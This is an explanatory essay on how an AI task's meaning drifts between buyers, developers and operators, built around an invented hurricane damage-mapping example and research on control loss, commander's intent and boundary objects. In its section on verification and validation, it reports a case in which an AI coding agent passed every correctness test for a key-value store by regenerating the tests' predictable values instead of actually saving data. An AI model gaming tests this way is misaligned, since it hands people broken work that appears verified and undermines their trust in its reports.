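# How a Task's Meaning Changes Between the Buyers, Developers and Operators of AI

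## What buyers, developers and operators pass to one another

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence buy it from another organisation. The buyer, such as a hospital or a disaster agency, states the need, accepts the requirements and pays. The developer is the team that turns those requirements into a working system, and the operators are the people, such as nurses or inspectors, who use it in their daily work. The task passes between them at handoffs, usually along with a document, a dataset or a finished product.

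At each handoff, someone restates the task in the terms of another trade. An official's worry about families in unsafe houses becomes a clause in a contract, then a column in a dataset, and finally a coloured dot on a map. Meaning drift is a change in how people understand the task across these handoffs, whether or not anyone notices or intends it. It can leave a buyer with a system that meets every written measure but still fails at the job.

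The roles overlap somewhat in real purchases. The EU's AI Act distinguishes "providers" from "deployers", and under the definitions published by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, a provider can be a body that has someone else develop a system and then puts it into service under its own name. A ministry that commissions a model and brands it is therefore both buyer and legal provider. Not every purchase begins with a need, either. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 purchases for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) and found that vendors sometimes offered AI before the agency asked for it. One agency bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot, though the agency had written no requirement for one. In such a purchase, the developer is the first to write down an idea of the task.

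### One task in six forms

Suppose a state agency wants to find the homes that people can no longer live in after a hurricane. FEMA, the US disaster agency, bought an image-reading model for a similar task. The table gives an invented example of how the agency's task changes before it reaches the inspectors.

| Form | In the storm case | Who usually writes it | What the next party sees |
|---|---|---|---|
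| Need | Find the homes that are unfit to live in | Buyer | Meetings and memos, if anything |
| Requirement | "The system shall identify storm-damaged homes from aerial images" | Buyer, sometimes with a vendor's help | The contract |
| Target variable and labels | Roof damage, as annotators mark it on photographs | Developer | A line in the technical documents |
| Test metric | Recall and precision on photographs held back for testing | Developer, or a buyer with its own experts | Two percentages |
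| Alert threshold and screen | A red dot on each home that scores above a cut-off | Developer, sometimes with the buyer | The dots |
| Working procedure | Visit the red dots, as many as crews have time for | Operators and their supervisors | A count of visits, reported to the buyer |

A requirement is a written statement of what the system must do, which the buyer can use to decide whether to accept the system. US agencies define requirements before they award a contract, and officials at all five agencies that GAO studied found this difficult. All five also reported too little access to data scientists and similar experts, whose help some considered critical for defining requirements. In the storm case, the contract mentions damage but leaves the developer to decide exactly what a model should predict.

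That measurable quantity or category is the target variable. Often nobody has recorded the thing people care about, so the developer uses a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed one such choice from inside a company that sold car dealers the details of people who wanted loans despite poor credit. Managers wanted "better" leads. The teams agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance, but few dealers shared their decisions, so the teams turned to credit scores, which they had for about a tenth of the leads. People in the market believed approval was much more likely above 500, so the task became sorting people by whether they scored above or below that number. By the time the company halted the project, a business analyst had stopped describing the problem in terms of lead quality and was explaining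 the failure as a difficulty in telling one low credit score from another.

Each of those steps was sensible on its own, and developers have little guidance towards better ones. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 published methods for getting from a business need to a machine-learning specification. It divides the process into seven stages, from framing the problem to planning deployment. For the stage of choosing the machine-learning task, four methods offer partial guidance and none offers strong guidance. Yet a single business need can lead to very different tasks. A firm that wants to lose fewer customers could predict who will leave, predict when, sort customers into groups, or have a model recommend what to do about them.

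The available data limit the choice of what to predict. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, who described making do with records that others had collected for other reasons. They weighed validity (whether the target captures the intended concept) against accuracy, simplicity, cost and ease of reuse elsewhere. Several set a fixed minimum for accuracy, but participants were often flexible about validity. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found heart disease hard to predict and switched to a kidney measure. That project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist would have worried more about the switch if the model were for use in a clinic.

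Labels are the recorded answers from which a model learns. For storm damage, people usually produce them by looking at pictures. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 datasets for training damage models, all with labels that come from aerial images rather than building inspections. It also compares drone and satellite labels for the same 15,814 buildings, using the same damage scale. The two sets disagreed on at least 29% of buildings, with the satellite labels showing less damage. Both could be wrong, since flood damage may not be visible from above. Misread images can cause harm even when no model is involved. After Hurricane Laura, agencies relied on people's readings of drone images instead of visits, and the errors led to the demolition of houses that owners could have repaired.

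The developer then tests the model on examples held back from training. Recall is the share of true cases that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true. Both measures count a case as true if it is labeled true. Passi and Barocas point out that developers usually label the test data by the same process as the training data, so the score shows how well the model predicts the label. If the labels are wrong in the same way in both sets, the score won't reveal the error.

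The written information that operators receive comes mostly from the developer. In the European Commission's *Article 3* text of the AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The definition does not mention the buyer's need. Training can supplement these documents. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini and Perali, 2025) describes a project that trained 91 disaster practitioners for a drone-image model, which responders used during Hurricanes Debby and Helene. Such training is one of the few times an operator could ask what a label means.

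### The storm in numbers

In this invented example, a storm hits 1,000 homes. Of these, 100 are unfit to live in, 120 have visible roof damage, and 60 fall into both groups. The buyer wants to find the unfit homes, but the developer trains the model to detect visible roof damage. The model flags 90% of the roof-damaged homes that are unfit to live in, 90% of those that are fit, and no other homes.

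| Homes | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit, with roof damage | 60 | 54 |
| Unfit, without roof damage | 40 | 0 |
| Fit, with roof damage | 60 | 54 |
| Fit, without roof damage | 840 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 108 |

The developer reports a recall of 108/120, or 90%, and a precision of 108/108, or 100%. Measured against the need to find unfit homes, recall is 54/100, or 54%, and precision is 54/108, or 50%. Both pairs are correct. If operators have time to inspect 60 homes and choose them at random from those flagged, they can expect to find 30 of the 100 unfit homes.

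A better detector of roof damage would hardly help. A perfect one would flag all 120 damaged roofs, but only 60 of those are on unfit homes, so the 60 inspections would still find 30 unfit homes. The 40 unfit homes with sound roofs (flooded ones, say) would stay off the list however good the model became. If the developer had achieved the same 90% recall and 100% precision on unfitness itself, the model would have flagged 90 homes and every inspection would have found an unfit one. Without a model, 60 inspections chosen at random from all 1,000 homes would find about six. The system is five times better than chance, which is one reason the operators might never suspect a problem.

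The 50% is plausible. In *Damage-TriageFormer*, Xiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a damage model on images from two hurricanes and the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Their labelling rules count a building as habitable if less than half of its roof surface is damaged and there is no damage below the roof. That class made up 1,561 of the 3,176 damaged buildings in their test set, or 49%. A buyer who asked for "damaged buildings" but wanted uninhabitable ones would have got a list in which about half the buildings had been labelled habitable by annotators, without an inspector checking them.

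### What can change

In the hypothetical storm example, only the category changed, from "unfit" to "roof-damaged". Three other things can also change between buyer and operator, each independently of the rest.

An output's purpose can change while the output stays the same. According to *Quantifying roof damage after wind hazards* (2026), decision makers need the damaged roof area to rank repairs and allocate temporary roofing, so roof damage is a good target for those tasks. If the agency later uses the same map to decide which families need shelter, the map serves a purpose nobody designed it for.

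A category's definition can change gradually as well as be replaced outright. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed needed a rule for finding diabetic dogs in veterinary records. Vets could recognise the disease but could not state a rule for it, so they and the data scientist spent 20 to 30 rounds checking cases that didn't fit and amending the definition. They accepted that about a tenth of cases would still be misclassified. The changes brought the definition closer to what the vets meant, which shows that a definition can change in a handoff without losing its intended meaning.

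Third, the cases covered may change. Another participant in the same study built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results, and the clinic meant to run the model on everyone. This problem didn't show in the accuracy figures, and the team dropped the project after finding no way around it.

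Last, the parties can weigh each kind of error differently. Xiao and colleagues list, for each of their damage classes, the decision it might inform and the harm a mistake would do. If a model misses partial structural damage, people may stay in a dangerous building, while a false report of such damage takes up scarce inspectors' time. Lowering the alert threshold reduces the first harm but increases the second, because it flags more homes, including sound ones. Whoever sets the threshold decides, perhaps without knowing it, how many wasted visits are acceptable to avoid missing one damaged home, and the buyer may never have discussed that tradeoff.

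### Failures of other kinds

Meaning drift is easy to confuse with model drift, which GAO describes as "decreasing reliability over time". *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three changes in the data that can cause model drift. Here, x stands for the model's inputs and y for the correct label.

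- In covariate shift, the mix of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x), the chance of each label given the input, stays the same. The next storm might hit a region with tiled roofs.
- In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same, as when a milder storm damages fewer roofs that look just like the earlier ones.
- In concept drift, p(y | x) itself changes while p(x) does not. A tarpaulin on a roof might once have meant storm damage and now mean routine repairs.

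None of this happened in the invented storm. The model worked on the day exactly as it had in testing, and a monitor that compared the two would have reported no problem. The two kinds of drift can overlap. Dolin and colleagues, for example, count new medical guidelines among the causes of concept drift. When a profession revises what counts as a disease, the meaning of the task changes, but the change will show up in the monitor's statistics only if someone relabels the cases.

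A product can also miss its specification even when everyone agrees on its purpose, as it would if the developer had promised to find 90% of damaged roofs and the model found only 70%. Engineers have long distinguished between failing to meet a specification and failing to serve a purpose. NASA uses "verification" for proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and "validation" for showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. The storm model passes verification because it meets the contract in the table, but it fails validation.

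*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer version of the same distinction for software that AI agents write. A requirement gap is a difference between what people intend and what they wrote down. A model gap is a difference between the operating conditions they assumed and the real ones. An evaluation gap exists when the tests accept a product that violates its written requirements. In one case, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. No one had thought to write down that the program must save the data. The agent made it six times faster by regenerating the test's predictable values on the fly instead of storing them, and the program passed every correctness test.

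Their scheme also shows why the contract's wording matters in the storm case. If the wording was "damaged homes", the fault is a requirement gap and the developer did what the buyer asked. If it was "homes unfit to live in", the developer broke the specification, and tests built on roof labels failed to catch it. The model, its scores and the 30 wasted inspections would be the same in both cases.

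### Four explanations

People who study these handoffs explain in four ways why a task's meaning changes. Some argue that each handoff loses part of the buyer's intent. Others argue that specialists cannot take over a task without redefining it in their own terms, and that they cooperate through boundary objects, which several groups share but interpret differently. A third group points to incentives, arguing that the parties want different things and each restates the task to suit itself. A fourth holds that operators should adapt the task because they meet conditions that buyers and developers did not foresee. These groups disagree about whether most of the meaning changes when someone chooses what to predict, whether written requirements can preserve it, whether people who work across the boundaries help, and whether general-purpose models remove the problem or move it elsewhere.

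## The view that intent is lost at each handoff

In the simplest explanation of meaning drift, the buyer knows what it wants, but each group passes on its own version of the need, and every version leaves something out. Honest, competent people who agree with each other and share an aim can still build the wrong system if enough of them stand between the person with the need and the person with the tool.

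### Control loss

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson proposed that firms do not grow without limit because a manager's intentions are gradually lost as they pass down to the shop floor. He took the mechanism from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a line, each person working only from the previous copy. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes one series in which eighteen people redrew an owl in turn and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Bartlett noticed that people in such chains were often satisfied with their copies and believed they had dropped only unimportant details.

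Williamson wrote a for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a is 0.8 at every handoff. The first subordinate satisfies 0.8 of the intent. The second works only from what the first passed on, and so satisfies 0.8 of 0.8, or 0.64. After n handoffs the surviving fraction A is

A = a × a × … × a = aⁿ

If each person keeps 80% of the intent they receive, about 51% (0.8³) remains after three handoffs. The 80% is only an illustration, and the fractions need not be equal. For example, two handoffs that keep 90% and 95% together keep 85.5%. Williamson's version uses an exponent of n − 1 because he counted levels of management, and n levels have n − 1 handoffs between them.

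The limit on a firm's size follows from the same power. If each manager supervises ten people, three handoffs connect the top manager to 1,000 workers. If a is 0.8, those workers contribute as much to the top manager's aims as 512 perfectly directed workers would, while ten workers under a single manager would do the work of eight. Each added layer lowers useful output per worker but not wages, so at some size another layer costs more than it brings in.

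Adding people to the chain can still make sense if they improve every handoff. Suppose a buyer hires an integrator, a firm that works between the buyer and the developer, which turns three handoffs into four. Three handoffs that each keep 80% of the intent preserve about 51% of it (0.8³). To match that, each of the four handoffs must keep at least 85% (0.846⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Williamson held that control loss occurs even when subordinates fully share their superiors' objectives, and that it gets worse when they do not. He applied this to reports travelling up as well as instructions travelling down, because both pass through the same layers. In the storm example, the agency learns how its model performed from a count of inspectors' visits. If reports lose a fifth of their content at each of three handoffs on the way back, 0.8⁶, or 26%, survives the round trip. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn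 extend this point with a simulation, arguing that the leaders of every organisation eventually know too little to diagnose what has gone wrong, even if nothing outside the organisation changes.

Evidence from real organisations does not fit the formula neatly. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* tested for control loss using 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments. It distinguished output control, where managers judge people by results, from behaviour control, where they supervise how people work. Output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss. Behaviour control showed almost no consistency between levels, and further analysis suggested that it depended on local conditions.

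So there is probably no single a, and numbers may be preserved much better than explanations. This only partly helps a buyer, because a target of 90% recall could pass unchanged from the contract to the test report without the model doing what the buyer needs. In the storm example, the developer reported 90% recall, but the model found 54% of the unfit homes.

### Seventy clearances

Political scientists have made a similar calculation. In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) studied a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California. They counted 70 separate agreements, which they called clearances, that the programme needed from its many participants. If each clearance has probability p and none affects the others, the chance of obtaining all 70 is p⁷⁰. The last column of the table reflects a reply to them by allowing one independent second attempt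 at each clearance, which raises the chance of obtaining it from p to 1 − (1 − p)².

| Chance of each clearance | All 70 at the first attempt | All 70 with one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 6 million | 6% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% |
| 99% | 49% | 99% |

Even if participants agreed 99 times out of 100, half of all programmes would fail on the first attempt. The book's subtitle is a joke about how surprising it is, given these odds, that any federal programme works.

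Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the multiplication leaves out what officials do. They try again after a refusal, which is the case shown in the last column. They also bundle agreements. If 70 agreements are grouped into ten packages, and each package has an 80% chance of approval per attempt and one retry, the programme succeeds 66% of the time. Agreements also influence one another. If the first participant has an 80% chance of agreeing, and that agreement raises the chance of each of the other 69 to 99%, the overall chance is 40%, compared with one in six million if all 70 agreements are independent and each has an 80% chance.

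Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, went further and found no empirical basis for the probabilities. He concluded that the model fits one special case of how programmes are carried out, and that success may even require organisations to depend on one another. The clearance count therefore shows how quickly small risks multiply if they are independent, but it doesn't measure how often programmes fail.

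However, Bowen's reply is weaker against lost meaning than against lost approvals. An official who is refused approval knows it and can try again, but a developer who reads "storm-damaged homes" as "homes with damaged roofs" gets no refusal, so persistence only helps once somebody notices the misunderstanding.

### What a later reader cannot recover

A skilled developer might hope to work out what the buyer meant from a poor contract. Information theory sets a limit on this. Let X be the buyer's need, Y the contract and Z the system, and suppose the developer knows nothing about this buyer's need except what the contract conveys. Mathematicians write this as a chain, X → Y → Z. Mutual information, I(X;Y), measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data-processing inequality is then

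I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

In words, nothing that anyone does to a message can increase the information it carries about its source. The proof takes two lines. The information that Y and Z jointly carry about X can be split up in either order:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z | Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y | Z)

The second term on the left is zero because Z adds no information about X once Y is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

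Suppose a disaster agency is equally likely to want any of four lists: homes unfit to live in, roofs that need tarpaulins, blocked roads or broken bridges. Identifying the right list takes two bits of information, but the agency writes only "damaged homes" or "damaged transport links" in the contract, which supplies one bit. A developer who reads "damaged homes" has to guess between unfit homes and roofs, and will be right half the time regardless of the team's skill or the model's size.

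One telephone call to the buyer would settle the question. The buyer's answer, W, does not pass through the contract, so the chain no longer describes the situation. The developer now has I(X;Y,W) = I(X;Y) + I(X;W | Y) bits of information about X, which is at least as much as the contract alone supplied. Here the call adds the missing bit. Past work with disaster agencies can help in the same way, because it gives the developer clues to the need that the contract left out.

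Williamson's fractions can be used to estimate how much an imperfect second channel might help. Suppose an operator receives the buyer's intent through three handoffs that each preserve 80% of it, and also hears from the buyer directly through a channel that preserves 80%. If the two routes lose things independently, a point is lost only if both routes lose it, which happens with probability 0.488 × 0.2, or about 10%. The operator then gets about 90% of the intent instead of 51%, provided they can tell which version to believe when the two conflict. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated organisations with 3 to 11 levels to explore similar remedies, including dual hierarchies, mentoring and stronger ties between managers and their direct subordinates.

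The economists Marris and Mueller argued that effective monitoring could offset errors in a chain of command. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject their model because no copy can reflect an original better than the original itself. That is true, but a monitor who can ask the author of a message directly what it meant can compare the copy with the original and correct the copy.

The inequality doesn't specify how much information a given handoff loses, and a handoff can lose none. It also applies to information about the need, not to usefulness. A developer can turn a vague contract into something far more useful than the contract without knowing any more about what the buyer wanted.

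### An experiment with four battalions

In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer and researcher, tested how well intent survives a single handoff. US commanders add a statement of intent to each order so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits the situation.

Two tank battalions, one mechanised infantry battalion and one cavalry squadron took part. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend a sector and be prepared to counterattack. The commanders and their staffs had a week to write a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. The battalion commanders knew the research was about intent, but the company commanders had been told only that they were practising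 how to develop orders.

An investigator then wrote two reports of a changed situation for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their specific missions but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objectives. In the other, they had completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to guide them in both. Each battalion commander said what they would expect the companies to do, each company commander said what their company would do, and the battalion commander judged whether the two matched.

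There were 32 episodes, two reports for each of 16 company commanders. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the responses (53%) as matching their intent. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and chose the expected action by coincidence. In three more, the response differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander's reasoning was broadly right. Excluding those six leaves 11 matches, or 34% of the 32 episodes.

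All of these officers had already presented their plans to the commander whose intent they later missed. The briefings did not reveal their differences because, as long as the plan held, officers with different ideas of its purpose could describe the same actions. A buyer who reviews a developer's design document is in a similar position. The agency and the developer can both approve "identify storm-damaged homes from aerial images" and discover that they meant different things only when a flood damages homes but leaves their roofs intact.

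But some failures happened after the intent had been passed on. Unsuccessful company commanders generally did not refer to the statement of intent they had received. Some stuck to their assigned mission even when events nearby had made it pointless. In some pairs, the two officers disagreed about what a standard military term meant. Successful commanders worked out where the forces were, went back to the order and its statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. Pairs had worked together for between a week and 21 months, and the data did not suggest that longer acquaintance helped.

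The experiment had only 32 episodes, and they were not independent because some came from the same officer. Even if they had been, a 95% confidence interval around 34% would run from about 20% to 52%. The experiment tested one link, from battalion to company, in situations that the investigator had designed to strain the plan. On ordinary days the plan works and the question of intent does not come up. It would therefore be a mistake to put 0.34 into Williamson's formula and conclude that 4% of intent survives three handoffs.

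### Stating values and rehearsing surprises

Military statements of intent often contain the wrong kind of detail. One brigade commander in training wrote a long one that was mostly instructions to particular units. When a subordinate asked what his own unit's mission was, the commander replied with some irritation that if the unit failed, another force would not be able to get through. That reply was arguably the better statement of intent, because it gave the reason for the task and left the method open.

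*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) compared these two styles in a simulated law-enforcement task. Commanders and subordinates ranked the same possible courses of action, and the researchers correlated the rankings. When missions changed unexpectedly, the rankings agreed more if commanders had stated the values for prioritising actions than if they had stated which specific actions they preferred. For the storm agency, an equivalent could be "leaving a family in an unsafe house is worse than ten wasted visits". A developer could use that sentence to set an alert threshold, and an inspector could use it to decide whether to check a flooded street that wasn't flagged.

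Written orders leave out some of what a commander wants. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) uses a distinction between explicit intent, the wording of an order, and implicit intent, the expectations and limits behind it. Two commanders can issue the same statement and mean different things by it. Orvis and colleagues designed a pocket-sized folding card to help leaders bring out such differences. The leader describes a situation, asks "what if" something changed, and discusses the answers and the reasoning behind them.

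They tried the method on 166 soldiers in 49 teams. After about 25 minutes of instruction, each team spent 45 to 75 minutes on two scenarios, one tactical and one social. Subordinates' questionnaire answers matched their leaders' more closely afterwards, and 70% of participants reported learning something about the leader's intent. But there was no comparison group, and some teams had met only that day, so an hour of conversation on any subject might have brought their answers closer. The questionnaires also did not test whether people would make the right decision when a plan failed, which was where Shattuck's company commanders had gone wrong.

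### Evidence from AI projects

AI developers have made a similar complaint. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers who had at least five years' experience of building models. The first of the five root causes it lists is that people in industry often misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem they want AI to solve. In RAND's example, business leaders ask for an algorithm to tell them what price to set for a product, when they need the price with the greatest profit margin. A team that doesn't know this could reasonably predict the price that sells the most units.

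These interviews are now a historical record of how projects went wrong up to 2024, and they give only the developers' side. A buyer might have blamed the developers for not asking. The interviews also didn't measure how often projects fail. RAND's own newsletter attributed a failure rate above 80% to "some estimates", but TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?* dropped that qualification when it passed the figure on, introducing it as something that "new research has claimed".

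If developers often receive the wrong problem, better methods for specifying it might help. The 2026 review by Trabelsi and colleagues covers 18 existing methods and suggests that their guidance is weakest where business terms have to be translated into statistical ones. Five methods give strong guidance on framing the business problem, two on turning it into a question or decision, and five on specifying the data, but none does on choosing the machine-learning task. Fifteen of the 18 nevertheless list a task or algorithm among the things a project should produce.

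The four methods that give partial help each stop short in a different place:

- GR4ML breaks business goals into questions but has no rules for getting from a question to a task. When its developers tried it in healthcare, that step remained underspecified.
- AI Use Cases matches problems to broad abilities such as prediction, without settling what kind of prediction.
- BDDS looks for the root cause of a business problem and uses it to frame a question, but its advice on AI methods stays general.
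- SmartML selects an algorithm automatically once someone has decided that the task is classification.

The second author independently rated six of the methods and agreed completely with the first about this stage. However, the review assesses published guidance, and many teams may manage well without any. It also gives a reason to doubt that a handoff is like copying, because Trabelsi and colleagues argue that statistical constructs have no counterpart in the original problem statement. A developer who chooses between classification and regression is adding something the buyer never supplied, much as a translator must choose a gender for a noun that had none.

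### Requirements that people can trace and test

People who hold the loss view want the buyer's intent written down, linked to every later decision and tested at the end. In Williamson's terms, this raises *a*, the share of intent preserved at each handoff. Small gains compound, so at 0.95 per handoff, three handoffs preserve 86% of the intent instead of 51%. Trabelsi and colleagues sketch what such a record might look like for a bank.

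| Step | What the record contains | Note on the link to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reduce fraud losses by 20% | Expected reduction of 12–25%, medium confidence |
| Decision | Flag fraudulent transactions for review | 80% caught, 5% false positives |
| Task | Sort transactions into two classes, with a threshold | 50,000 samples and industry benchmarks |
| Metric | Precision of at least 0.85 at recall of at least 0.80 | |

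The bank can see from the range beside the goal that the project could go roughly as expected and still miss 20%. A reader can also check the steps against one another. If "5% false positives" means that the system flags 5% of honest transactions, then the required precision is possible only if at least 26% of all transactions are fraudulent. At a fraud rate of 1%, precision would be about 14%. If the phrase means that 5% of the flags are wrong, precision is 95% and the difficulty disappears. Trabelsi and colleagues offer the example as a sketch whose numbers would need calibration, but it illustrates the case for the remedy, because someone who sees the steps side by side can spot an ambiguity before it is built into the software.

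In the storm example, a trace would run from "find homes unfit to live in" to "roof damage visible from above", and someone would have to write down why the second stood for the first. The test would then use inspectors' verdicts instead of labels drawn on photographs. Inspecting 60 flagged homes would turn up about 30 fit ones, but the missed homes would be harder to find. The model left 892 homes unflagged, of which 46 were unfit, so 60 random inspections from that group would find about three. An agency that checked only the flagged homes would learn that half its list was wrong, but not that the list omitted nearly half of the unfit homes.

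### Whether there is an intent to lose

The buyer may often have no definite intent at the start, though this view assumes one. In the car-loan project, managers wanted "better" leads, and they and the data scientists negotiated what that meant as they went along. Trabelsi and colleagues recommend that teams compare several formulations of a business problem side by side. They also want teams to revisit earlier decisions in light of what they find in the data, including the objective if the data contain too little signal. If the developer's findings can change the goal, the developer helps to define the task rather than simply misunderstanding a finished request.

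Shattuck's results are open to the same doubt. The battalion commanders stated what they expected only after reading the report of the changed situation, so they may have held those expectations all along or formed them when asked. They also accepted three responses that differed substantially from their own, which suggests that their intent allowed for more than one answer. Restoring those three and removing only the coincidences gives a score of 14 of 32, or 44%.

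Defenders of the loss view can answer that people can lose an intent even if it was never precise. An agency may be unable to define "unfit to live in" and still know that a house with a metre of water in the kitchen qualifies. Its intent is then a range of acceptable outcomes, and a developer who settles on roof damage has left that range even if nobody could say exactly where it ends. A written trace can also allow for changes to the goal by recording who made them, when and why, so that the buyer can tell which ones it agreed to.

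The answer is good, but it means the mathematics covers less of the process. Williamson's a is a fraction of an intent that exists before the first handoff, and the X in the data-processing inequality must be settled before the contract is written. Where the buyer works out what it wants by talking to the developer, both apply only once the buyer has made up its mind, which in some projects may be after the developer has chosen what to predict.

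## The view that each specialist group remakes the task

An inspector, an image annotator and a benefits officer can mean different things by "damaged home". The inspector thinks of wiring, floors and mould, because their condition determines whether people can stay. The annotator thinks of missing roof tiles, because the job is to mark aerial photographs. The benefits officer thinks of a claim with an address and a date. Each uses the meaning their own work requires, and none of these meanings is a degraded version of another.

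According to the second explanation of meaning drift, the buyer's categories come from its work, just as the annotator's do. An agency uses the category "unfit to live in" because it has to decide who gets emergency shelter, and an agency with a different job would draw the line elsewhere. So there is no original version of the task, independent of anyone's work, for later parties to preserve. Even a developer with a perfect record of everything the agency said would have to turn the task into something a model can predict, because developers can't work on it in any other form.

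If this view is right, a change of meaning at a handoff is an ordinary part of getting the work done. People who understand a task differently still manage to finish it together, and the best-known attempt to explain how is a study of a natural history museum.

### Skins, specimens and prestige

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for it. She chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director.

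Grinnell and Alexander both wanted to collect California's animals before farms and towns displaced them, but for different reasons. Grinnell was working on a theory of how changing environments drive evolution, and he needed to know exactly which species lived together, where, and at what time of year. Alexander wanted a record of a disappearing landscape and showed little interest in the theory. The amateurs who collected for the museum liked going on expeditions and wanted recognition for their conservation work, while trappers wanted money. Grinnell wrote to Alexander that university administrators measured her work in dollars.

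Trappers valued a dead bobcat for the price of its skin, while the museum needed it as evidence, with the skull intact. Alexander complained that she could hardly get a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head.

The museum nevertheless built a collection that biologists could use for decades. Star and Griesemer credit this partly to standardised methods. Grinnell told collectors to record the exact place and altitude, label everything in a fixed way, and write full notes even when the information seemed to have little value. His rules explained how to collect but not why, so someone who knew nothing about evolutionary theory could follow them correctly. They also had to be simple enough to follow while camping in the wilderness and chasing small animals, since amateurs who found them too tiresome could stop.

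In Star and Griesemer's account, the groups needed boundary objects as well as methods. A boundary object is something several groups share that is "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Groups define it loosely when they use it together and tightly when each uses it for its own work. On their maps of California, for example, collectors filled in the outline with trails and campsites, while biologists filled in the same outline with shaded ecological zones. The two groups could agree on where to collect without accepting each other's maps.

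Star and Griesemer describe four types. The right-hand column of the table adds a possible counterpart for each in the invented storm case.

| Type of boundary object | In the museum | In the storm case |
|---|---|---|
| Repository: an indexed collection from which each group takes what it needs | The stored specimens | An archive of aerial photographs |
| Ideal type: a description vague enough to fit many cases | The idea of a species | A damage scale from "none" to "destroyed" |
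| Coincident boundaries: one outline with different contents | The map of California | A county map on which annotators mark roofs and inspectors mark routes |
| Standardised form: a fixed way to report from scattered places | The sheet that collectors filled in for each animal | The inspectors' checklist |

Earlier sociologists had used "translation" to describe how a scientist wins allies, but at the museum several parties were trying to win one another over at the same time. They never agreed on one purpose. Star and Griesemer conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". By the same reasoning, a hospital, a developer and a ward of nurses could work well with an AI risk score that each understands differently.

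However, groups can cooperate only if their uses of a shared object are compatible. Star and Griesemer mention an expedition to Mongolia, where local people dissolved fossils and drank them, and protected the fossil beds from visiting palaeontologists. Both groups recognised the fossils and valued them, but they did not cooperate, because drinking the fossils destroyed specimens that the palaeontologists wanted for museums.

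### The American flag

With a definition this broad, a researcher can find boundary objects almost anywhere. Star returned to the problem in 2010, using the American flag as an example. Stoytcheva's *The American flag in context* summarises Star's argument that studying the networks of people whose work meets through the flag is more interesting than just calling it a boundary object because people interpret it differently.

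This restriction is useful because people interpret nearly everything differently. Someone who calls a hospital's risk score a boundary object should be able to name the groups that use it, describe what each does with it, and show how one group's use affects another's. The restriction also suggests why a buyer can't create cooperation by ordering a dashboard. According to *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, people who try to engineer such objects may go wrong by focusing on the object and neglecting the process that would produce it.

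A boundary object that connects two groups may also fail to connect a third, as *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)* points out, and it may stop working as the groups' needs change. In a purchase with three parties, a specification can serve the buyer and the developer well but be useless to a nurse. Star also described a cycle in which boundary objects become standards, and people then create new objects to handle whatever the standards leave out.

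Rahlmeier and Hopf (2024), in *Bridging Fields of Practice*, tried to apply the term strictly to data science. They interviewed 14 people from six projects, including a data scientist and at least one colleague from another field on each project. Their first list had more than 80 candidate objects. They then removed objects that only one person used, objects too rigid to adapt, and tools such as shared workspaces. This left 54 objects, still nine per project, including requirement lists, sketches, dashboards, tickets and the finished application.

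They also found, more surprisingly, that the data scientists struggled to make a "lowest common denominator" for colleagues with few data skills. Star and Griesemer had listed this, a version that satisfies everyone's minimum demands, among the ways to manage conflicting views. But a model simplified that far no longer conveyed its risks and limits, so the data scientists trained their colleagues instead. In one company, the business side later began bringing the data scientists its own requests. The colleagues' understanding had changed, a change that Grinnell never asked of his trappers.

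### Words, interpretations and stakes

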